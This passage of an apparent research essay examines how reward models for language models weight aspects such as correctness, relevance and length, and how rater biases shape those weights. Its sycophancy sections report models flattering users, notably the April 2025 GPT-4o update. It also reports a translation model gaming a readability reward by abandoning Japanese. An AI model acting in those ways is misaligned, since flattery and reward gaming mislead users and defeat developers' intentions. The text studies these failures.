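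Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, let the weights change from one turn of a conversation to the next, because someone in distress may need comfort first and advice later. Their method, CARE, uses a language model to write a rubric for each turn, with weights for three kinds of empathy: understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings, and helping them to act. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

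The researchers first trained the rubric-writing model on 1,500 example rubrics, then on 2,800 pairs of replies, each judged by three people. In the second stage, they rewarded the model when its rubric scored the preferred reply higher than the other. For given criteria, this reward is a weighted sum of the three score gaps, so putting all the weight on the kind of empathy with the largest expected gap maximises it. A second reward compares the order of the weights, but not their sizes, with the support strategies in the preferred reply. Neither reward favours weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over weights of 1, 0 and 0, so any balance between the three must come from the example rubrics. Logistic regression, by contrast, penalises overconfident predictions, which makes the size of each weight meaningful.

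CARE still improved the trained model. Huang and colleagues replaced the original reward in MICA, an existing training method, with CARE's reward. The policy's score on the EMPA empathy benchmark rose from 28.1 to 81.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and from 25.4 to 36.7 with GPT-5.5, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the judge. CARE also rewrites the criteria at every turn, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the rewritten criteria from that of the weights.

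### Learning the criteria as well

Most of these methods fit weights to a list of aspects that someone has already written. Recent work on rubrics learns the list from preferences too. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which covers image-generating models, a language model proposes criteria and a judge scores pairs of images on each one. A sparse logistic regression, which sets many weights to exactly zero, then fits the weights to people's choices. The method discards the criteria with zero weight, looks for pairs that the remaining criteria get wrong, proposes new criteria to handle them, and repeats the process.

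*Auto-Rubric* (2025) focuses on the wording of the criteria. It drafts criteria that explain individual preferences, then condenses them into a small set that covers as much as possible with little repetition. People can read and edit this set, as they can a list of weights.

Searching for criteria makes overfitting more likely. If a language model proposes hundreds of them, a few will match the recorded choices by luck, and the regression will keep those. The developer needs a fresh set of judgements to find out which criteria still predict people's choices.

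### What can go wrong in the estimate

The fitted weights can be badly wrong even when the reward predicts people's choices well. An invented example shows how this happens. Ninety people each compare a different pair of answers. In 80 of the pairs, one answer scores a point higher on both correctness and relevance, and 64 of the 80 people choose it. In the other 10 pairs, one answer is a point more correct and the other is a point more relevant. The weights depend on what these last ten people do:

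| Number who choose the more correct answer | Weight of correctness | Weight of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 7 of 10 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 1.79 | −0.41 |

The 80 pairs determine only the sum of the two weights, which is ln(64/16), or 1.39. The other ten determine how that sum is divided. Suppose that 70% of the population would choose the more correct answer in such pairs, so that the true weight of relevance is 0.27. About 15% of samples of ten will still contain nine or ten such choices, and the fitted weight of relevance will then be negative. The weights in every row of the table give the same predictions for the 80 ordinary pairs, so overall accuracy does little to reveal the error. However, a policy trained with the weights in the last row would earn a higher reward for giving less relevant answers.

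Weights are harder to estimate precisely when the aspects are correlated, and having few judgements makes this worse. In a linear regression with two aspects whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. For helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, r is 0.943, so a developer would need about nine times as many judgements to estimate the two weights as precisely as if the aspects were uncorrelated. The effect is much the same in logistic regression. Generated rubrics are prone to this problem. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that earlier methods for writing them often produced redundant and overlapping criteria.

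The published weights of Go and colleagues look unstable too. These are some of their coefficients for HH-RLHF:

| Feature | Weight with scores from GPT-3.5 | Weight with scores from Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |

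Negative weights are surprising because a higher score means a better answer on every feature in the table. The rank correlation between the two models' coefficients is only 0.27 across all fourteen features, although Go and colleagues describe their order as generally consistent, with a few exceptions. Both columns use the same people's choices, and only the model that scored the features differed. Flan-T5-XL's readability scores may have measured something other than readability. Or, since most of the features were positively correlated, other features may already have accounted for what made readable answers attractive. Either way, the right-hand column doesn't show that people prefer irrelevant answers.

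Go and colleagues found that two rewards agreed closely once each had been fitted to more than about 500 comparisons. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the weights agreed, because two sets of weights can produce similar rewards even when they weight correlated aspects quite differently.

If all ten people in the invented example had chosen the more correct answer, the regression would have no finite solution, because larger weights would always fit a little better. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for choices between sequences of actions. Under the usual model, even infinitely many preferences may not be enough to recover the reward if people choose without any noise. Inconsistent choices help because they show how close a decision was.

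The usual remedy is to add a penalty for large weights, as Go and colleagues did. A penalty on the squares of the weights tends to pull the weights of correlated aspects towards each other. A penalty on their absolute values tends to keep one of the correlated aspects and set the other's weight to zero. This second method, a form of sparse regression, produces a short, readable rubric, but the aspect it drops may matter to people just as much as the similar one it keeps.

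Developers can also forbid negative weights. In the last row of the invented example, that would set relevance to 0 and correctness to 1.46. The model would then predict that 81% of people choose the more correct answer in every pair, which fits the data almost as well. The policy would no longer gain reward by being irrelevant, but it would not lose any either. However, an aspect that people dislike, such as verbosity, would also get a weight of 0 unless the developer reversed the scale and scored concision instead. The restriction also biases the estimates upwards, because an aspect people don't care about will sometimes get a positive weight by chance, and no negative estimates remain to balance these out.

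The size of a weight also depends on the units of its score. A weight of −0.002 per word takes 0.4 off the reward for a 200-word response, half of what one point of correctness adds at a weight of 0.8. The units don't affect the predictions of a plain regression, but they do matter if the regression penalises large weights. Most of the penalty then falls on aspects scored from 0 to 1, which need much larger weights than an aspect measured in words. Standardising the scores first, as both Walker and Go did with their colleagues, avoids this. The developer then has to use the same means and standard deviations when computing the reward, because the weights were fitted to scores on that scale.

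The treatment of ties affects the fitted weights. When Wang and colleagues turned the HelpSteer2 ratings into preferences for another training method, they discarded every pair with equal helpfulness scores, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs. Knox and colleagues kept ties and counted each as half a choice for either side. Suppose that 100 people compare answers that differ by one point of correctness. Sixty choose the more correct answer, 20 choose the other, and 20 have no preference. The weight of correctness is ln(60/20), or 1.10, if the ties are discarded, and ln(70/30), or 0.85, if they are split.

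Discarding ties can distort the trade-offs between aspects if ties are more common for some aspects than for others. For example, people may often call a tie when two responses differ in length, but rarely when one contains a factual error. Discarding ties would then remove mostly cases in which length didn't matter, so the fitted weights would overstate how much people care about length. If ties were equally common for every aspect, discarding them would inflate all the weights alike and leave the trade-offs unchanged.

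## What people's overall judgements reward

Weights fitted to overall judgements reflect whatever drove those judgements, including raters' mistakes and first impressions. A patient might say that accuracy matters most in a medical answer, choose the more confident of two answers, and regret the choice on learning that the answer was wrong. A regression on choices recovers only what those choices reward, which can differ both from what people say they value and from what serves them on reflection.

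### Stated priorities and actual ratings

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, lets researchers compare the first two. Participants rated the importance of several aspects from 0 to 100, then talked to language models and rated up to four answers to the same opening prompt. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. On average, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6, factuality at 88.7 and creativity at 69.8. The survey had no question about length.

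The researchers then computed twelve features from the text of each answer and used a regression to see which were associated with higher ratings on the 100-point scale. They compared only answers to the same prompt and controlled for differences between the models. Length had the strongest association, with ratings 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation of extra length. The figure for relevance, measured as similarity in meaning to the prompt, was 3.69. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or disclaimers about being an AI with 2.14 fewer.

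This doesn't show that people care more about length than about truth. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, and the stand-in for "factual and informative" was the density of numbers and capitalised words. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one may often have been more useful. In their written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones.

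Participants who said they gave an aspect high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they didn't reliably favour answers with more of the text feature meant to represent that aspect. People also tended to perceive longer answers as more factual, so someone trying to reward factuality can end up rewarding length.

### Preferences that differ between datasets

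Chen and colleagues chose their twelve features in advance, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used an algorithm to find features in seven preference datasets. For each dataset they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. A language model described each feature in words. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length held constant.

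People consistently favoured direct, on-topic answers and preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. Most other preferences depended on the dataset. The table gives examples from four datasets, with the change in win rate in percentage points. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

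| Dataset | A feature people favoured | A feature people disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7) | Help with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Refusal to express an opinion on controversial topics (−14) |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusal of the user's request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |

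Some preferences reversed from one dataset to another. HH-RLHF's annotators wanted the model to deflect unethical requests, while LMArena's voters voted against refusals and often chose the unsafe answer. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Weights fitted to one of these datasets may therefore not suit the users of another, and weights fitted to a mixture may be a compromise that neither group wants.

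Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so their results provide little evidence of how much people reward correctness. The shared preference for formatting is also hard to interpret, because a list can make a good answer easier to follow or a poor one look organised. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 votes from a French arena, notes that earlier work on LMArena couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

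### Padded reviews

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) separated length from quality by adding words to reviews without adding content. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and padded them by repeating headings and summaries, writing out multiple-choice answers in full and copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words.

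The 458 evaluators were reviewers or meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing) of other papers at the conference. Each read one review, in either its original or its padded version at random, and had the paper to consult. On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. The evaluators also rated four aspects on five-point scales:

| | Increase from padding | Increase as a share of the scale's range |
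|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.56 | 9% |
| Coverage | 0.83 | 21% |
| Constructiveness | 0.37 | 9% |
| Substantiation | 0.31 | 8% |
| Understanding | 0.25 | 6% |

Rating the aspects separately did little to keep padding from raising scores. Padded reviews covered nothing new, but their coverage scores rose more than twice as much as their overall quality scores, relative to each scale.

The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and nothing depended on their ratings, so they may have read less carefully. Still, random assignment makes this better evidence of a bias than any correlation between length and ratings. The bias was moderate, as nearly tripling a review's length raised its rating by about half a point.

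### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined whether factual and other errors lower overall ratings. They asked crowdworkers to check 900 outputs for ten types of error. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A different group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a sparse regression of the overall ratings on the errors.

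Six types of error lowered the ratings. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresenting the source material had much smaller ones. The four types with zero weight, including harmful content, each occurred in less than 1% of outputs, so their zero weights reflect a lack of data and don't show that people are indifferent to harm.

The weight on factual errors may be small because people don't care much about such errors or fail to notice them. Noisy labels may also contribute, because random mistakes in recording factual errors shrink their fitted weight. Annotators agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

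A second experiment showed that people do miss errors, especially when the tone is confident. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. Crowdworkers also saw more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers attribute the lower error rate to cautious answers being shorter and making fewer claims. They concede that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, but the labels would have to be badly wrong to reverse that comparison.

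Overall ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. A developer who fits weights to such ratings would probably give assertiveness a positive weight if it is one of the aspects. If it isn't, part of its effect may end up in the weight on "correctness", because raters mistake one for the other.

The first experiment also provides evidence of a halo effect, which HelpSteer2's correlations couldn't. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but there was no reason to expect them to contain more false statements or contradict themselves more often. Annotators still marked more of both errors in them, which suggests that a bad overall impression affected how they judged the separate aspects.

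### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human choices reward it. They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of the HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of human choices in new data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

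Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, so agreement was one modest influence among many. The size of its effect was hard to estimate because the coefficients for matching stated and implied views were correlated, so Sharma and colleagues reported only their combined effect.

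In a harder test, crowdworkers judged answers to 266 common misconceptions, choosing each time between one that convincingly endorsed the misconception and a truthful one that explained the mistake. They mostly preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The crowdworkers hadn't stated the false beliefs themselves and couldn't look anything up, so a false answer could win by persuading them without flattering them.

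People with a personal stake may be more biased. At NeurIPS, Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of evaluations in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and one rejection. The reviews in each pair had similar lengths and similar ratings from non-authors. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale, and their scores for all four aspects showed the same bias.

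Agreement isn't always a fault, of course. A good answer agrees with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. Their margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

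| | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement seems reasonable, because it was stronger when the user was right. But LMArena's voters favoured agreement most strongly in the bottom row, where it was unwarranted. The margins aren't adjusted for length or tone, so agreement may not have caused all of the difference.

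Community Alignment's margin is low partly because the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of its pairs. With those ties excluded, people chose the more agreeable answer 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets. The remaining gap may come from the choice of annotators, their instructions or the kinds of claims in the data.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) makes a narrower comparison, between preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they accepted the user's framing of the problem no more often than the rejected ones. Together with Sharma's and Bhattacharjee's results, this supports the view that people prefer agreeable answers, though unevenly.

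Human choices probably aren't the only source of sycophancy in trained models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, each model's score was already at least 92% of what it was afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

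### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. The account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so it doesn't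 establish how much the ratings contributed.

A new signal can weaken an old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, while the new thumbs signal scores it three points above. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer earns −1 + 0.4 × 3 = 0.2 points more than the honest one.

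OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The user trial was a poor safeguard against it because the trial relied on the same sort of immediate approval as the new reward.

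In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People can click thumbs-up before they follow the advice or check the facts, so a click is weak evidence of what they would find useful on reflection. Even later, they may not notice a problem with the answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which such models misled novices and made people more overconfident. A more direct test would be to have people judge the same answers again after checking or acting on them.

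### When designers disagree with raters

Developers should not automatically overrule raters who depart from their guidelines, because the guidelines may be wrong. Community Alignment's annotators strongly disfavoured answers about sustainability, although 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. A designer who corrected this preference as a bias against environmental concern would have rewarded irrelevant advice.

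The definition of sycophancy is disputed. *FIGS* (2026) argues that ELEPHANT's scoring counts warmth as sycophancy. Most of the cold replies written for the paper to score as low as possible on ELEPHANT's measures failed FIGS's own test of appropriate emotional validation. Someone who has just lost a job may be right to prefer the warmer answer.

Movva and colleagues did overrule some raters, reversing up to 1,000 LMArena votes in which a refusal had lost to an unsafe answer. A reward model trained on the altered data chose correctly on 46.2% of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, up from 8.9% (guessing would have scored 25%), and did about as well as before on everything else. But the benchmark's creators also had to decide which answers count as safe, so the scores don't show whether the voters or the designers were right. Few people would defend votes for help with a crime,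 but LMArena's voters also disfavoured answers that avoided sexual roleplay, and whether a chatbot should offer that to adults is a question of values.

A useful test for correcting a vote is whether the rater would change it if they knew what the designer knows. A rater who missed a factual error probably would, so the correction serves the rater's own aims. A rater who understood both answers and still prefers the blunter one has made no mistake, and a designer who reverses that vote is imposing a different preference. This can be justified, for example to protect other people, but it is a policy decision and shouldn't be presented as data cleaning.

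### Reducing the biases

Expertise alone doesn't remove these biases. Goldberg's evaluators were experts who had access to the paper, and they still rated padded reviews higher. The effect was smaller among meta-reviewers (0.39 points) than among ordinary reviewers (0.58), but with only 124 meta-reviewers the difference could easily be chance. Choosing raters without a personal stake looks more promising, since people who hadn't written the paper showed no strong tendency to favour positive reviews. But an outsider may not know what the user wanted.

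Careful checking probably helps people catch factual errors. Hosking and colleagues found errors that crowdworkers had missed, but they also knew what to look for. Neither their study nor the padding experiment varied how long people spent on an answer, so neither shows how much extra time would help.

Clear guidelines may also weaken the link between length and ratings. Trained annotators scored verbosity separately in HelpSteer2, and those scores were almost unrelated to helpfulness. In PRISM, length was the strongest predictor of ratings. But the two sets of answers were very different, so the guidelines may not explain the contrast.

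Developers can also correct for a known bias such as length by including it in the regression when they fit the weights, so that the other weights don't absorb its effect, and then leaving it out of the reward. This works if length influences only the overall judgement. In the padding experiment, length also inflated the aspect scores, especially coverage, so a positive weight on coverage would still reward padding. The developer would then have to remove the effect of length from the coverage scores, as ArmoRM's developers did with verbosity. But this also removes credit that some longer answers deserve for covering more.

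## Equal weights and the actual influence of each aspect

Fitting weights takes many human judgements, and the biases in those judgements carry over to the weights. A developer can avoid both problems by giving every aspect the same weight. Psychologists studied this option in the 1970s and found that equal weights often predict new cases about as well as fitted ones, and sometimes better. But their result depends on conditions that a reward for a language model may not meet. Equal weights also don't guarantee that each aspect has equal influence on the trained model.

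### The case for equal weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviews the evidence, much of it from a 1974 paper with Corrigan. They compared ways of predicting an outcome from several measures, such as a student's grades from test scores, college record and ratings by peers. One method fitted the weights by regression. Another put every measure on a common scale and added them up. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of their examples:

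| Outcome | People | Measures | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The fitted weights did best on the cases used to fit them. On new cases they did worse than equal weights in both groups of students, because the regression had partly fitted noise. Equal weights avoid this error because they aren't estimated from the data. With 861 patients there was enough data to fit better weights, and they did much better than equal weights. Dawes estimates that the two methods do equally well at 15 or 20 cases per measure.

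Even random weights did fairly well, as long as each had the right sign. Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of weights for each example, and the resulting predictions had an average correlation of 0.51 with the Illinois grades and 0.39 with the faculty ratings.

The weights matter so little because rewards with very different weights can still be highly correlated. Suppose that X and Y are two uncorrelated aspects on the same scale, and that one developer uses X + 2Y as the reward while another uses 2X + Y. They disagree by a factor of four about the relative importance of the aspects, but their rewards have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y themselves have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the rewards rises to 0.93. For two aspects as similar as helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, it is 0.99.

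Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argues that equal weights lose little accuracy even when the best weights are known exactly. With standardised, uncorrelated measures, the share of the outcome's variance lost to a wrong weight is the square of the error, so an error of 0.1 loses only 1%. Wainer advises turning every measure so that a higher score is better, dropping any whose direction is unclear, standardising the rest and adding them up.

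The advice to use equal weights assumes that a higher rating on each aspect indicates better overall quality and that the aspects correlate positively. The advantage of equal weights over fitted ones also depends on having little data. For language models, each of these conditions holds only in some cases.

Correctness should obviously raise the reward, but the direction is not obvious for length, on which PRISM's participants disagreed. A developer with 20,000 comparisons and 14 aspects, as Go and colleagues had, has plenty of data, so estimation error is a weak reason to prefer equal weights. It is a much stronger reason when a language model writes a new rubric for every prompt, because a criterion that appears on only one prompt has almost no data from which to estimate its weight.

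### Predicting and choosing

The remaining condition, positive correlation, fails when aspects conflict. The correlation between the two developers' rewards falls to 0.50 if X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, and to zero if X and Y have a correlation of −0.8.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that such conflict between aspects is normal when the aim is to choose the best option. Nobody needs weights to reject an option that is worse than another on every aspect. Among the options that remain, a gain on one aspect usually means a loss on another. Suppose that someone's true weights for two aspects are 0.75 and 0.25. If the aspects are uncorrelated, the equally weighted total correlates at 0.89 with that person's evaluations and explains 80% of their variance. If the aspects correlate at −0.93, which McClelland obtains for a moderate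 trade-off, it explains only 12.4%.

The wrong weights can then lead to a worse choice. In one of McClelland's examples, the Automobile Club of Southern California weighted 11 attributes of cars. Of 24 cars, the one ranked first with the club's weights scored 68 points, while the one ranked first with equal weights scored 59 on the club's scale. Weights based only on the order of importance (11 for the most important, 10 for the next, and so on) led to the same car as the club's weights. A developer who doubts the exact weights may still be confident about their order, which equal weights don't reflect.

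Dawes's examples are about prediction across all cases, including many that are good or bad in every respect. Training is closer to choosing the best case, because it pushes the policy towards whatever earns the highest reward. Early in training, some answers may be better than others on every aspect, and any positive weights will favour them. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, more of the remaining differences are likely to be trade-offs between aspects, where the choice of weights matters. So even if equal weights predict well across a broad sample of answers, that doesn't show they are safe to train on.

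### Equal weights, unequal influence

Dawes insists on standardising the measures before adding them. Without this step, giving equal weights to an exam score in the hundreds and a grade average between 0 and 4 would be "nonsensical". Yet rewards are often weighted sums of raw scores.

Suppose that a policy writes a group of answers to one prompt and a judge scores them on two independent aspects, each with a weight of 1. The standard deviation of the scores within the group is 0.3 for correctness and 0.03 for clarity. Because the aspects are independent, the variance of the reward is the sum of their variances:

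0.3² + 0.03² = 0.09 + 0.0009 = 0.0909

Correctness accounts for 0.09/0.0909, or 99%, of the variance in the reward, so the reward ranks the answers almost entirely by correctness even though the stated weights are equal. Clarity would need a weight of 10 to have as much influence as correctness.

GRPO's normalisation doesn't correct the unequal influence of correctness and clarity, because it happens after their scores are added. It divides the whole reward by its standard deviation, here about 0.30, which scales both parts by the same factor. An answer one standard deviation above average on correctness gains 0.995 in advantage, compared with 0.0995 for an answer equally far above average on clarity. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, also leaves the proportions unchanged.

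Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a general formula for large groups. With the weights already included in the scores, the correlation between aspect i and the advantage is

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ σ_i)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the aspect's scores, σ is that of the total reward, and X_i is the sum of the aspect's covariances with all the others. This correlation is a useful measure of actual influence. It is high for an aspect that varies a lot or tends to rise with the other aspects, and low for one that the others work against.

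The four answers to the medical question, A to D, show both effects. With equal weights, the influence of each aspect is:

| | Standard deviation of the scores | Correlation with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.12 | 0.14 |
| Relevance | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Concision | 1.48 | 0.43 |

Correctness has almost no influence, although it has a third of the stated weight and its scores vary more than those for relevance. In this group the more correct answers are usually less concise, and concision scores vary more than correctness scores, so concision cancels most of the effect of correctness. Relevance has the most influence because more relevant answers also tend to score higher on both correctness and concision.

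An aspect's influence depends partly on how much its scores vary among answers to the same prompt, which can't be inferred from the range of the scale. If every answer scores 8 out of 10 for politeness, politeness has no influence on that update, whatever its weight. Influence also changes during training. Once the policy is always polite, its politeness scores stop varying and the remaining aspects determine the advantage.

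This isn't always a fault, because if all the answers are nearly equally clear, it may be right to choose between them on correctness. Raw scores preserve how little the answers differ in clarity, as long as a point means roughly the same on each aspect. When the scales are arbitrary, as with many learned scores, an aspect's influence may depend only on the units it happens to be measured in.

### Reward gain imbalance

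Some of the spread in scores comes from the judge model. Its confidence may be high on whether an answer includes a dosage and much lower on whether the answer is well organised. If the scores reflect that confidence, the dosage scores will be more spread out, and the dosage criterion will have much more effect on the reward.

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this effect using a judge's raw score, log P(Yes) − log P(No). They define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the average gain was 22.0, with a standard deviation of about 9.3 across criteria. Under equal weights, meeting a high-gain criterion therefore raises the reward much more than meeting a low-gain one.

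They take the better of two answers to be the one that meets more criteria. The difference between the two rewards then has exactly three parts:

R_i − R_j = B + G + E

B, the base signal, is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain and the judge made no random errors. G is the effect of unequal gains. E, the residual, combines the deviations of individual scores from the judge's averages.

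Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 5 and 5, so the average is 10. Answer i meets the second and third criteria, and answer j meets only the first. Because i meets one more criterion, B is 10/3, or 3.3. Each criterion that i meets has a gain 5 below average, and the one that j meets has a gain 10 above average, so G is (−5 − 5 − 10)/3, or −6.7. If E is zero, the difference is −3.3, and j, the worse answer, gets the higher reward.

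G can also help when the better answer meets the high-gain criteria. On PointRubric, a dataset that labels whether each answer meets each criterion, Mistral-7B's raw scores correctly ranked 99.00% of pairs in which G favoured the better answer and 86.44% of those in which G favoured the worse one.

Giving every criterion the same gain made the reward's rankings less accurate on two datasets tested by Fan and colleagues. They used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have, to shift and rescale the scores so that answers failing a criterion averaged 0 and answers meeting it averaged 1. The share of groups in which the reward ranked every pair correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset. On the other, with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

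The rescaling sets G to zero but enlarges E. Suppose two criteria have gains of 20 and 2, and the judge's random error on both has a standard deviation of 2. Dividing by the gains changes the standard deviations to 0.1 and 1, so the errors are now ten times as large on the second criterion, where the judge could barely tell good answers from bad. Before the rescaling, the unequal gains limited that criterion's influence.

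The drop may be this large partly because Fan and colleagues estimated the gains separately within each group of answers, and the groups in the second dataset had only six answers each. With so few answers, some estimated gains will be close to zero by chance, and dividing by them produces very large errors. Averaging the gains over many prompts might make the drop smaller.

Stated weights didn't reliably control the ranking either. PointRubric has official weights of 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. Fan and colleagues tested using these weights both to define the correct ranking and to compute the reward. Exact ranking was worse than with equal weights in four of ten settings and the same in two. A weight of 3 has three times its intended effect if the criterion's gain is three times the average, and no extra effect if its gain is a third of the average.

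Their own solution limits extreme scores without dividing by anything. For each group of answers, it splits the scores into a low and a high cluster and finds the median of each. Any score below the lower median or above the higher one is then moved to that median. If the medians are −8 and 6, a score of 25 becomes 6. This raised exact ranking from 75.30% to 77.22% with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99% to 42.12% in the setting where equalising the gains did the most harm.

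The difference was larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria each, using three random seeds for each reward. The model's average score on WritingBench, which runs from 10 to 100, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores and to 52.2 with clipped scores. Both rewards used equal weights, so the larger gain with clipped scores came from changing the scores' actual influence.

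### Normalising each aspect before adding

MO-GRPO and a later method, GDPO, are also meant to even out the influence of the aspects, but they need no labels. Both normalise the scores for each aspect before adding them, whereas GRPO normalises the total. For each aspect, MO-GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, then adds up the results to get the advantage. In the example with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.03, correctness and clarity then each contribute half of the variance.

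When K uncorrelated aspects are normalised and given equal weights, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. Correlated aspects still differ in influence. In the medical example, normalising raises the correlation for correctness from 0.14 to 0.37, lowers it for concision from 0.43 to 0.21 and leaves it at nearly 1 for relevance. Answer A, which is correct but rambling, still gets a negative advantage.

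Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation from English into Japanese. They used BLEURT to measure accuracy and jReadability to measure how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability score varied more within groups than the accuracy score. Under GRPO, a small Llama model learnt to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether, and one of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability.

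| Llama, English to Japanese | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
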